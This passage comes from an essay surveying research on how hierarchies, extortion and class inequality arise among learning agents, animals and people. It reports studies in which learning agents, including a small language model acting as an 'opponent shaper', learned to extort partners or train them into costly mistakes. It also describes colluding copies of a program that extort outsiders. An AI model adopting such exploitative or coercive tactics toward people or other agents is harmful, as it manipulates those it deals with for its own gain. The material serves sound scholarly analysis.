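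Another test by Rachum and colleagues supports this explanation. They moved a few experienced agents into a new population and filled the remaining places with untrained ones. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, a median of 80% of the newcomers' relationships with one another matched those in the original hierarchy, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The newcomers had never met the agents they replaced, but they had the same identity numbers, and the experienced agents pressed against some numbers and yielded to others. A newcomer that met little resistance from them evidently became bolder towards the other newcomers too, and so took on the rank of the agent it replaced.

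Rachum and colleagues also tested what happens when agents can't tell who they are facing. They replaced the opponent's identifying number with a random one in a share of episodes, using eleven levels from none to all, and trained ten populations at each level. The more accurately agents could identify their opponents, the larger the gap between how often the two members of a pair pressed. When identities are completely hidden, an agent can't treat one opponent differently from another.

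Dominance rankings can form without individual recognition, however. Some DomWorld agents cannot recognise individuals but can see how dominant an opponent is, as some animals can from posture or scent. Hemelrijk found that these agents' ranks separated more clearly than those of agents relying on memory. Agents need some signal to decide whether to compete or yield, and in the experiment by Rachum and colleagues, identity was the only one.

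The experiment has other limits. It used one learning algorithm, and in preliminary trials with faster learning, agents held a rank for a while and then switched. Rachum and colleagues also found similar patterns of ties in populations of twelve agents and groups of twelve mice, but this is weak evidence because they had chosen the learning speed that made the two look most alike. Most importantly, the agents could only press or yield. They met only in pairs, so they could not form alliances against those at the top.

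Little research has followed up on this directly, and Rachum's list of papers contains no sequel. *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, a 2025 paper, comes closest. It reports that agents trained on an avoidance task also settled into unequal roles resembling those in the game of Chicken.

### What each rank earns

In this experiment, each agent's average reward under a strict ranking can be calculated exactly. The top agent presses in every meeting and earns 5 each time. The second presses against four opponents and loses 2 when it yields to the top agent, so it averages (4 × 5 − 2)/5 = 3.6.

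| Rank | Opponents that yield to it | Opponents it yields to | Average reward per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | −0.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | −2.0 |

The average across all six agents is 1.5. If they played the mixed equilibrium instead of settling into roles, each would average about −0.77. Five of the six therefore do better with the ranking, and only the lowest does worse. Rachum and colleagues recommend dominance hierarchies as a way to coordinate artificial agents, and these numbers give some support for that, but the group average does not show that the lowest-ranked agent is worse off.

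Whether a ranking benefits the group also depends on the chosen rewards. If pressing against a yielder earned 1 instead of 5, with everything else unchanged, the game would still be Chicken, but agents in a ranking would average −0.5 each. In the mixed equilibrium, agents would press only one time in nine and average about −0.22. The ranking would therefore leave the average agent worse off, even though it would prevent every fight.

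Under the original rewards, taking turns would spread the 1.5 evenly, but these agents lacked the memory it requires. Memory can change what agents learn, though the evidence comes from a different game. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) studied learning agents in a cooperation dilemma and found that knowing an opponent's identity hindered cooperation when agents could see only the opponent's last action. A cooperative agent had to learn how to treat many different opponents, while a defector could profit by learning to exploit just one. When agents could see the last five or ten actions, they relied less on identity. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison in Chicken.

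Even without memory, the agents could have been much more equal. Suppose three of them each pressed against three opponents and the other three each pressed against two, with the relationships forming cycles. The first three would then average 2.2 and the others 0.8, and no agent would lose overall. No agent could gain by changing its behaviour alone, so this arrangement is just as stable in game-theoretic terms as a strict ranking. Of the 32,768 possible sets of results, 2,640 have this form, more than three times the number of strict rankings. Yet the agents nearly always ended up with a strict ranking, so the extreme inequality must come from how they learned.

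### What low rank costs animals

For animals, the harms of low rank include injuries and hunger. *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* models animals whose ways of learning from fights evolve over generations. In most pairs, the first contest settled which animal was dominant, so most of the damage came early. Animals in the middle ranks fought the most, but in many cases those at the bottom accumulated the most damage. This pattern did not hold when the reproductive success at stake went mostly to the top ranks and low-ranked animals could still have some offspring without fighting. Fighting did more harm when more of the animals' reproductive success was at stake and when the top ranks took a larger share of it.

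The review *Integrating behaviour, physiology, and immune response to social stress in fish* notes that even after the early fights, keeping a position takes repeated conflicts, which are themselves a source of stress. Among rainbow trout, one fish or a small group may take most of the food.

A group can even benefit when its weakest members go hungry. Hemelrijk describes a model of social spiders in which colonies survived food shortages longer if dominant individuals ate first than if all members got about the same amount. Unequal shares allowed a few spiders to grow large enough to reproduce when equal shares could have left them all too small.

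### A hierarchy that needed mutation

Mao and Tino (2026), in *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, simulated agents that evolve but do not learn. Each agent has an ability score of around 100, fixed for life. Agents look for food in groups of three, where one becomes the "speaker" and the others listen, and they reproduce in pairs. Mao and Tino call a population hierarchical if influence runs mostly one way, from speakers to listeners. Their hierarchy is about who follows whom and involves no pressing or yielding.

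The researchers measured hierarchy with an index from the study of food webs. The index is 0 for perfect layers and close to 1 when there is no clear direction. They ran each setting 20 times for 30,000 steps. When mutations typically changed a child's ability by 0.1 points or less, the index stayed above 0.9 and no stable hierarchy formed. With mutations of 1 or 2 points, stable hierarchies formed consistently. At 0.5 points, some runs produced one and others didn't. The spread of abilities at the start mainly affected the early stages.

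The rules made abler agents more likely to become speakers and gave them larger shares of food and more offspring. Children's scores were also closer to the stronger parent's. For example, before mutation, parents with scores of 100 and 110 would have a child with a score of 109.5.

The rule for choosing speakers probably explains much of the result. The chance of speaking rises exponentially with ability, at a rate set by a parameter. If that parameter is 1, an agent that is 0.1 points abler than its two equal partners speaks 36% of the time, barely more than a third. With a lead of 1 point it speaks 58% of the time, and with a lead of 2 points 79%. Small mutations would therefore leave agents with nearly equal chances of speaking, while larger ones keep producing clear favourites. Under the food rule, a 1-point lead has almost no effect, since the abler agent would get about 33.6% of the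 food.

The study is therefore useful for showing how a small difference can grow when the rules reward it, and that the difference may have to be renewed in every generation. It is much weaker evidence that self-interested agents create hierarchies on their own, because its agents follow fixed rules that already favour the more able agents.

### Whether such a ranking is domination

The lowest-ranked agent in the experiment by Rachum and colleagues does badly and cannot leave, which fits part of the definition of domination. But it can make the same moves as the top-ranked agent, so its weakness comes entirely from what the agents have learned to expect of one another.

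Rebellion could therefore benefit the lowest agent in the long run. Suppose it starts pressing against just one of its superiors and loses 8 points per meeting. If the superior eventually gives in, the rebel gains 7 points in every later meeting, so about twelve rounds of winning would make up for ten rounds of fighting. But an agent learning by trial and error responds mostly to the immediate loss and goes back to yielding. *The centennial of the pecking order* quotes Schjelderup-Ebbe's 1922 paper, in which he observed that a pecking order could change when a hen rebelled against her "despot", his term for the upper hen in a pair.

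DomWorld comes closer to domination in one respect, because losing reduces an agent's actual ability to win. Low-ranked agents become weaker than high-ranked ones and cannot escape their rank simply by changing their minds. But a winner can do little to a loser except chase it a short distance, and cannot control what the loser does afterwards.

The learning agents' results depend heavily on the rule that no agent can refuse to play. If either agent could decline a meeting, leaving both with 0, the lower-ranked agent in every pair would do better to decline than to yield and lose 2, and the higher-ranked agent would no longer earn 5. To gain anything from the agents below it, a high-ranked agent would have to make meeting better for them than declining, or stop them from declining. An agent that could stop others from declining would have a power they lacked, and the ranking would then start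 to become domination.

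## Exploitation by threat in repeated interactions

An agent that expects to play the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner again can reward that partner for cooperating or punish it for defecting, which is impossible in a single game. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

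Tit-for-tat can keep a selfish partner cooperating. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner that defects once and then goes back to cooperating earns 5 and then 0, when it could have earned 3 twice. It gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so if the chance of a next round is at least two in three, it can't expect to gain by defecting once, and it would do even worse by defecting in every round.

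Repeated play can still leave players with unequal shares. By the folk theorem, a result in game theory, repetition creates many new equilibria, and *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (2021) points out that one player earns more than the other in most of them.

### How an extortion strategy works

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a simple way for one player to force such an inequality on another. A player's surplus is the amount by which its average payoff exceeds 1, the payoff for joint defection. An extortion strategy makes the extorter's surplus a fixed multiple of the victim's, whatever the victim does.

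Suppose the multiple is 3. The extorter sets its chance of cooperating using only the previous round. It starts with 1 if it cooperated in that round and 0 if it defected. It then takes its own surplus from that round, subtracts three times the victim's, divides the result by 26 and adds this to the starting number.

| Previous round | Extorter's surplus | Victim's surplus | Adjustment | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
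|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4/26 | 22/26 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13/26 | 13/26 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 4 | −1 | +7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) gives an elementary proof that this works. If the extorter's surplus averaged more than three times the victim's, the adjustments would be positive on average, and the extorter's chance of cooperating would keep rising. But a probability can't go above 1 or below 0, so over a long game the adjustments must average zero. That happens only if the extorter's average surplus is exactly three times the victim's. The proof holds for any strategy the victim uses, and Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory doesn't help the victim.

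If the victim always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. The extorter then averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and the victim averages (7 × 3)/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. If the victim always defects, both players soon defect permanently and earn 1 each. The victim therefore does best by cooperating fully, even though most of the benefit goes to the extorter.

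Each increase in the multiple adds less to the extorter's earnings. At a multiple of 5, the extorter earns at most 3.94, while the victim earns 1.59. However high the multiple, the extorter can't earn more than 4.33, and at that limit the victim would earn 1 and have no reason to cooperate. At a multiple of 1, the strategy can be tit-for-tat. The option to leave also limits extortion. A victim that could earn 2 elsewhere would accept a multiple of at most 8/3.

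When two extorters with fixed strategies meet, each one's surplus must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so each extorter earns 1. An agent that must choose between extorting and always cooperating is therefore playing Chicken. It earns more by extorting a cooperator (3.73, versus 3 for cooperating), but more by cooperating with an extorter (1.91, versus 1 for extorting). Two such agents could settle into lasting roles, with one extorting and the other cooperating, much like the hens.

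The victim can also hurt the extorter. If it never cooperates, it loses 0.91 per round and the extorter loses 2.73. Whether refusing makes sense depends on whether the extorter might change its strategy in response. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If the victim only adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score, they advise the extorter to "go to lunch" and leave its strategy running.

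### Extorters in an evolving population

In an evolving population, successful strategies spread, so a successful extorter increasingly meets other extorters. Suppose a large population contains only full cooperators and extorters with a multiple of 3. The extorters spread until they make up four-ninths of the population, at which point both types average about 2.52. Each extorter outscores every cooperator it meets, but it scores so poorly against other extorters that its overall average is no higher than a cooperator's. This balance is fragile, because a newcomer that always defected would average 3.22 and spread.

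Hilbe and colleagues simulated more varied populations and found that extortion lasted only in very small ones. In their example, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the partner gains 3. Extorters with a multiple of 100 compete with players using "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. In a group of three extorters and two such players, the extorters average 0.57 points and the others 0.51. In a huge population with the same proportions, the extorters average only 0.45 and the others 0.81. Extorters do better in the small group because nobody plays against itself, so each win-stay, lose-shift player has just one partner of its own kind, while each extorter has two victims.

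Extorters can even help cooperation get started. In a population that always defects, they do about as well as the defectors, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once they are common, win-stay, lose-shift can spread among them, because players using it do well against each other and still earn a little against extorters.

In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) find that "generous" strategies tend to win in larger populations. A generous player cooperates fully with anyone who does the same and punishes defection only mildly. When cooperation breaks down, the generous player loses more than its partner does. Simulated populations of 100 players that began with extortion evolved towards generosity. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed all strategies based on the previous round, populations of more than a handful of players spent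 over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as expected by chance.

*Physics Breakthrough Disproves Fundamental Assumptions of the Chicago School* (2023) describes a re-run of Axelrod's tournament with extorters and generous players added. Extorters won the most head-to-head games, but a generous strategy had the highest total score, ahead of tit-for-tat.

Whether extortion survives also depends on how agents change strategy. In *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) placed players on networks. Extortion died out when players copied their neighbours, but it could survive alongside four other strategies under another updating rule.

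Extortion does much better between two separate populations than within one, because extorters in the same population never play each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 40 hosts, each with its own 20 symbionts (organisms that live in or on a host). When hosts and symbionts evolved at the same rate, both ended up always defecting. When the symbionts evolved 200 times faster, they first gained by exploiting their hosts. The hosts then evolved extortion strategies, the symbionts quickly adapted by cooperating, and the hosts' surplus ended up more than ten times as large.

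The slower population won because its strategies stayed in place long enough for the faster one to give in. A slow host is also less likely to ruin the arrangement by switching to outright defection once its symbionts cooperate. This result is the closest these models come to a hierarchy, because every member of one group has an advantage over its partners in the other. But the two groups and their different speeds were built into the model.

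### People who faced extorting programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. Against any of the four, a student could expect to earn the most by cooperating in every round.

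The extorters averaged €0.19 and €0.21 per round, more than their human partners but less than the generous programs, which averaged about €0.24. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extorters and 67.7% against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extorter never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program.

Against the stronger extorter, a person who cooperated 10% less lost €0.011 per round and cost the program €0.029, or 2.6 times as much. This is close to the theoretical prediction of 3 times, the multiple used in the program's strategy. More than half of all participants said that a wish for equality had affected their decisions.

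A self-interested agent has no such wish, so this is weak evidence that artificial agents would resist. Even people may not resist for long. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), extortion earned more than generosity when the experiment was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extorting programs ended up averaging more than mutual cooperation would have earned them. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extorters are also harder to discipline if they get a bonus for beating their partners. Developers who train an agent to outscore its opponents give it a similar incentive.

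Both sides had the same moves in these experiments, but *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) gave one player in each group the power to replace another. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 became extorters. They averaged 27.1 cents, while the 16 who did not extort averaged 22.1. The extorters' partners averaged 16.1 cents, although they cooperated in 59.2% of rounds and the extorters in 37.1%. A player who can replace others resembles Pettit's employer, who can fire a worker at will. Here extortion came with domination, but the rules of the experiment created the domination, and more than half of the players with this power didn't use it to extort.

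### Agents that learn to extort

An ordinary learning agent treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two such agents usually learn to defect. Researchers therefore developed *opponent shaping*, in which an agent accounts for how its behaviour changes what its partner learns. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two early results. In 2018, agents using a method called LOLA, which relies on an explicit model of how the partner learns, rediscovered tit-for-tat. In 2022, agents using M-FOS, which needs no such model, rediscovered extortion without being programmed to use it.

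Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tried this with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. One copy was an ordinary learner that updated after every 20-round game. The other, the "shaper", updated only after five games, so it could learn how its behaviour in one game affected its partner in the next. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

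| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 4 and the other player earned 0. Even the most extreme extortion strategy could have earned only about 3.67 per round. The shaper earned more because its partner kept cooperating while getting almost nothing, though the partner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 per round by always defecting. The shaper had trained its partner to make a mistake, which left the partner worse off than a victim of Press and Dyson's extortion, for whom giving in is the best response.

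In Chicken, ordinary learners averaged 2, but in each run one of them ended up with about 3 and the other with about 1. The outcome was therefore already unequal without shaping, but with shaping the shaper won every time. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they cooperate, but cooperating alone earns nothing. There the shaper's self-interest led it to teach its partner to cooperate, which roughly tripled both payoffs. The experiment used a single small model that could only choose between two moves, and never put two shapers against each other.

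In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) did let extorters meet. Their agents were small neural networks that played 100-round games and remembered everything that had happened in the current game. Agents gained 1 each if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector gained 2 and its victim lost 1.

They first trained an agent against thousands of simple programs with randomly chosen rules. Since the agent didn't know which program it was facing, it learned to identify the program during the game and adapt to it.

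Next they froze this agent's network, so the agent could still adapt within a game but no longer learned between games, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that adapts to increase its own reward will cooperate if its partner makes cooperation slightly more rewarding than defection. With the main training method, the extorter's average reward was about 0.9, slightly less than the 1 it would have received from full mutual cooperation. With a more standard method, it was about 1.25.

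Weis and colleagues then trained two of these extorters against each other. Two extorters with fixed strategies end up defecting against each other, but these agents could adapt. Each rewarded the other for cooperating, so both cooperated more within each game, and further training reinforced the change. With the standard method, however, some pairs later went back to defecting.

Finally, Weis and colleagues trained new agents from scratch, which played half their games against another learning agent and half against random simple programs. These agents learned to cooperate with each other. But when the researchers removed the simple programs, or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents ended up defecting against each other. In both cases, the agents had less need to work out their partner's strategy during the game, so they never became adaptable enough to extort.

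The ability to extort thus led to equality between these agents, but they had the same design and learned at the same speed. Partway through training, they already defected heavily against simple programs that, unlike tit-for-tat, did not reciprocate. In a society with both kinds of agent, the learning agents could cooperate with each other while exploiting programs that can't retaliate.

### Commitments and readable source code

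An extorter's threat works only if the victim believes the extorter will carry it out. People find it hard to prove that they will, but a program could do so by publishing its source code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium* in 2004. In this equilibrium, each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing a move, and no player can gain by submitting a different program.

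This makes cooperation possible even in a single prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate and earn 3. A player that submitted anything else would face a defector and earn at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

The same method can enforce extortion. Suppose program A defects with probability 4/11 if B's code is exactly what A's designer demanded, and always defects otherwise. Program B cooperates if A's code is exactly as expected, and defects otherwise. A then averages 3.73 and B 1.91, as in the repeated game, and neither player can do better by changing its program alone. Readable code makes both the fair and the extortionate agreement enforceable, but doesn't determine which one the players reach.

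That may depend on who commits first. If the extorter publishes its program and can't change it, the other player's best response is to give in. But if the potential victim first commits to tit-for-tat in a long repeated game, the extorter can do no better than cooperate, and both earn 3. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) similarly argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation. If one player commits to extortion and the other to tit-for-tat at the same time, each earns 1. Commitment therefore helps the victim as much as the extorter if both are equally able to commit.

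Making an agent's code readable may not protect it from threats. If only one agent's code is readable, the other can simulate it and find the most unequal terms it would accept. An agent that always adapts to its circumstances is especially exposed, because the simulation will show it giving in. Publishing code also proves little if the owner can replace the program the next day. If the agent is a large neural network, others could have all its parameters and still be unable to verify that it would never give in to a threat.

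Readable code could also remove extorters' main weakness in large populations: they do badly against each other. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) considered extorters that recognise their own kind and extort only outsiders. They expected the advantage to be short-lived, because opponents would evolve ways to defeat the recognition. An outsider might fake a visible mark, but it would be much harder to pass a check that its entire code is identical to the extorter's. Copies of one program could then cooperate with each other and extort everyone else, unless the outsiders also committed to refusing extortion.

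## Unequal shares from bargaining and trade

An extorter gets its larger share by punishing a partner that holds back. Agents can also end up with lasting unequal shares without threats, through haggling, differences in learning speed, unequal property, or luck alone.

### Labels that turn into classes

In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) simulated agents that meet in random pairs to divide a pie worth 100. Each agent demands 30, 50 or 70 without knowing the other's demand. If the two demands add up to 100 or less, both agents get what they asked for; otherwise both get nothing. Each agent remembers what its most recent opponents demanded and makes the demand that would earn it the most if the next opponent behaves like them, but occasionally it picks a demand at random.

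Demanding 30 always earns 30. Demanding 50 earns 50 unless the opponent demands 70, so if a share *h* of the opponents an agent remembers demanded 70, the agent expects to earn 50(1 − *h*) on average. It therefore prefers demanding 30 to demanding 50 when *h* is above 40%. Demanding 70 earns 70 against opponents who demand 30 and nothing against others, so it beats demanding 30 when more than three-sevenths (43%) of remembered opponents demanded 30.

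When all agents look alike, the only stable convention is an equal split. The agents can also stay for a long time in what Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state, where each agent demands either 30 or 70. Their demands often mismatch, so the average share falls to about 25. But agents keep switching between the two demands, so no lasting upper class forms.

Axtell and colleagues then labelled half the agents dark and half light, and each agent kept separate memories of the two groups. The labels had nothing to do with ability. But if some light agents happen to meet several dark agents that demand 70, they start demanding only 30 from dark agents. Dark agents then learn that demanding 70 from light agents works, and the pattern spreads. In one run with 100 agents, after 225 periods, agents split the pie equally with their own colour, but dark agents took 70 and light agents 30 when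 the two colours met. In another run, the light agents also made conflicting demands on each other, while the dark agents shared equally among themselves.

These classes last because a light agent that demands 50 from a dark one gets nothing. Axtell and colleagues found escapes from a class system too rare to study systematically, even with only ten agents of each colour, each remembering ten encounters and making 10% of its demands at random.

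Equal division still prevails in the very long run if random demands are rare, because more mistakes are needed to upset it. Suppose agents remember 20 encounters. An agent used to equal splits keeps demanding 50 until at least 8 of its 20 remembered opponents have demanded 70. A dark agent used to getting 70 switches to 50 after only 6 light opponents have demanded 50, since demanding 70 would then succeed 14 times in 20 and earn only 49 on average. If agents choose at random 20% of the time, as in the runs with 100 agents, each wrong demand comes up once in 15 encounters. The chance that an agent remembers enough mistakes to switch is then about 1 in 500 under the unequal convention and 1 in 80,000 under the equal one.

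Axtell and colleagues point out that people could never interact a million times each to reach equality. Software agents could, so they might reach it quickly. However, the time required grows exponentially with the number of agents and the length of their memories, so large societies of agents with long memories could stay unequal indefinitely.

The two groups are ranked and get unequal shares, but this is not domination, because light agents can do to dark agents whatever dark agents can do to them. It comes closer to exploitation, since dark agents profit from a weakness that has nothing to do with what either side deserves. The light agents could end it by acting together. If they all demanded 50, each would lose 30 per meeting until the dark agents gave in, and gain 20 per meeting afterwards. With a memory of 20, about six refusals each would be enough, and nine equal splits would make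 up for the loss. A light agent that refuses alone just loses 30 each time.

### Better terms for the slower learner

Both groups in this model learn at the same speed, so either can end up with the larger share. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found that when two species that benefit each other evolve at different speeds, the slower one can get more of the benefits. Biologists had generally expected fast evolution to be an advantage, as it is for a predator chasing its prey. They call that advantage the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place, so Bergstrom and Lachmann named the opposite result the Red King effect.

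In *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (University of Washington, 2002), Bergstrom describes ants that protect caterpillars from parasites in return for food. Caterpillars evolve to offer more if some ants leave to look for a better deal, while ants that stay eventually evolve to accept less, and the species that adapts faster gives in sooner.

Here is a simple version of the game, with species 1's payoff first:

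| | Species 2 yields | Species 2 presses |
|---|---|---|
| **Species 1 yields** | k, k | 1, 2 |
| **Species 1 presses** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* that evolving more slowly helps a species if k is greater than 1, which makes this a game of Chicken, and evolving faster helps if k is less than 1. This is because k determines which strategy earns more at the start. Suppose half of each species presses at first. Pressing then earns 1 on average, and yielding earns (k + 1)/2. If k is 1.5, yielding earns 1.25, so both species start to yield. Once the faster species is mostly yielding, the slower one does better by pressing. If k is 0.5, yielding earns only 0.75, so both species start to press, and the slower one ends up having to yield.

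Bergstrom and Lachmann's model had no mutations. When Veller and colleagues added rare ones, populations occasionally switched from one convention to the other, and over long periods many of the earlier results disappeared or reversed. For instance, a species' generation time no longer affected which side did better. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) found that faster evolution can also be better when each interaction involves many individuals, even if slower evolution is better in pairs.

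The philosopher Justin Bruner applied the idea to social groups in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*. In a population with 18 members of one group and 2 of another, where individuals meet at random, a minority member meets the other group in 18 of every 19 encounters, compared with 2 of 19 for a majority member. Minority members therefore get nine times as much practice dealing with the other group, so they adapt faster.

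O'Connor (2017) tested this in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, using agents like those of Axtell and colleagues to divide a resource of 10. When the low demand was 4.5 and the high demand 5.5, larger majorities were more likely to get the better terms, and in some settings they almost always did. When the low demand was only 1 or 2, an equal split was the most common result, but the minority was more likely than the majority to come out ahead. A simple calculation roughly explains the reversal. If opponents initially make each of the three demands equally often, a low demand of L always earns L, while the high demand succeeds a third of the time and earns (10 − L)/3 on average. The low demand is then better than the high one only if L is above 2.5.

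Risk aversion makes a small but certain share more attractive, and in O'Connor's simulations it turned the result against the minority even when the low demand was 2. Initial hostility, meaning a greater likelihood of opening with a high demand against strangers, had a similar effect. With a 90% majority and a low demand of 3, it raised the majority's chance of getting the better terms from 20% to about 85%. *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling* (Amadae and Watts, 2022) simulated the game of Chicken instead and found that majorities gain when the losses from fighting are large and minorities gain when they are small.

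There is some evidence that this happens with people. *On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin, 2019) reports 14 sessions in which six people bargained with two others over 100 rounds. Participants could demand only 4 or 6 out of 10, and they didn't know that there were two groups. The groups behaved almost identically in the first 20 rounds. In the last 20, minority members demanded 4 in 69% of rounds and majority members in 50%. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the experiment was small, and the paper calls it suggestive. *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution* (Feiten, 2023) argues that neither the experiments nor the models' resemblance to real societies strongly supports using the models to explain actual discrimination.

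The mechanism is easier to apply to software, where learning speed is a setting. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, show that when an online platform and its users adapt to each other, the side that updates less often effectively moves first, because the other side has time to adjust between its updates. Some ride-hailing drivers have taken advantage of this by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logging back on. But the faster side does not always lose when the slower side gains. In one standard setting, Zrnic and colleagues found that both sides did better when the users led.

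Learning more accurately can also be a disadvantage. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2025) modelled pairs of learners that differ in how reliably they switch to the better move. The more accurate learner earned more in the prisoner's dilemma, but the more erratic one earned more in one version of Chicken. When the erratic learner was in the worse role, yielding to the other, it had little to lose by refusing to yield. It therefore refused 45% of the times it reconsidered, and the accurate learner then tended to back down. When the erratic learner was in the better role, it had more to lose by changing, so it changed less often.

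Differences in learning speed don't always produce winners and losers. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports that learners with identical learning rates ended up always defecting in a repeated cooperation game, while learners with varied rates settled on a generous form of tit-for-tat and earned nearly the best possible payoffs.

The Red King effect gives one side better terms without giving it any power over the other, so it isn't domination. It also depends on the faster side adapting without looking ahead. An agent that understood the pattern could stop adjusting to a slow partner and wait for the partner to adjust. An agent's capability or learning speed alone therefore doesn't determine whether it gets the better terms.

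### Unequal property and classes

The bargaining models start everyone with an equal claim, whereas *A General Theory of Exploitation and Class* (1982), by the economist John Roemer, starts with unequal property. In *Ne Hic Saltaveris*, Skillman (2008) summarises Roemer as concluding that capitalist exploitation is essentially what happens when people trade while owning unequal amounts of scarce productive assets. Marx had placed more emphasis on what happens inside the workplace.

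In a small example economy, ten people each need 1 bushel of corn a week and want to work as little as possible. Without seed, it takes three days to grow a bushel on open land. With a bushel of seed, one day's work produces two bushels, or one after replacing the seed. If the economy has 5 bushels of seed and everyone owns half a bushel, each person works half a day with seed and a day and a half without it, for a total of two days.

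Now suppose two people own all the seed. The other eight can earn a third of a bushel per day on open land, so they will work for the owners at that wage. There is only enough seed for five days of work per week, so the eight compete for jobs and the wage stays at a third. They each work three days a week for their bushel. The owners don't work and still get about 1.7 bushels each.

The owners could lend out their seed instead of employing anyone, and charge two-thirds of a bushel in interest. A borrower would then keep a third of a bushel per day of work, as before, without having a boss.

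In Roemer's general theorem, people who make the best of what they own sort themselves into classes by wealth, without anyone assigning them. The richest only hire others, while people with somewhat less hire others and also work for themselves. People in the middle work only for themselves, and those below them depend partly or entirely on wages. On Roemer's initial definition, someone is exploited if they work longer than it took to produce the goods they can buy. By the theorem, everyone who must hire labour to do as well as possible is an exploiter, and everyone who must sell labour is exploited.

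The theorem assumes competitive markets, secure property, equally skilled workers and fairly simple technology. The link between wealth and exploitation also requires that richer people don't choose to work much more than poorer ones. Suppose a poor person owns a little seed but hardly wants to work, while a rich one has used up her own seed and wants to keep working. If she pays to use his, the poor person exploits the rich one when exploitation is measured in labour hours.

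Partly because of such cases, Roemer preferred a definition based on property. A group is exploited if leaving with an equal share of the assets would make it better off and everyone else worse off. The eight workers are exploited by this definition, because with half a bushel of seed each they would work two days instead of three.

Critics object that this definition leaves out the relationship between the two sides. Yoshihara (2016), in *A Progress Report on Marxian Economic Theory*, reviews the dispute, including alternative definitions by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright and by Vrousalis. Wright's definition requires that exploiters depend on the work of the people they exploit, while Vrousalis's requires domination. If the owners fenced off their seed and ignored everyone else, Roemer's test could still count the others as exploited, whereas Wright would call them oppressed.

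The owners' advantage also depends on seed being scarce. If they kept reinvesting until there was more seed than the workers could use, competition for workers would raise the wage to a full bushel per day, and the owners would earn nothing from their seed. The inequality would therefore last only if something kept seed scarce.

This economy is therefore exploitative by Roemer's test but not by Wertheimer's, since every price is the one a competitive market would produce. I think the case for domination is weaker, because workers can refuse any particular owner and earn just as much elsewhere. That would change if a single owner also controlled the open land, because anyone who displeased that owner would have nowhere else to go.

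### Fair trades that make one agent rich

Even agents with equal wealth and skill can end up extremely unequal. In 2002 the physicist Anirban Chakraborti described what researchers now call the yard-sale model. Two agents trade at a slightly wrong price, so one gains what the other loses, and a fair coin decides which. The amount is a fixed fraction of the poorer agent's wealth, so neither can lose more than they have.

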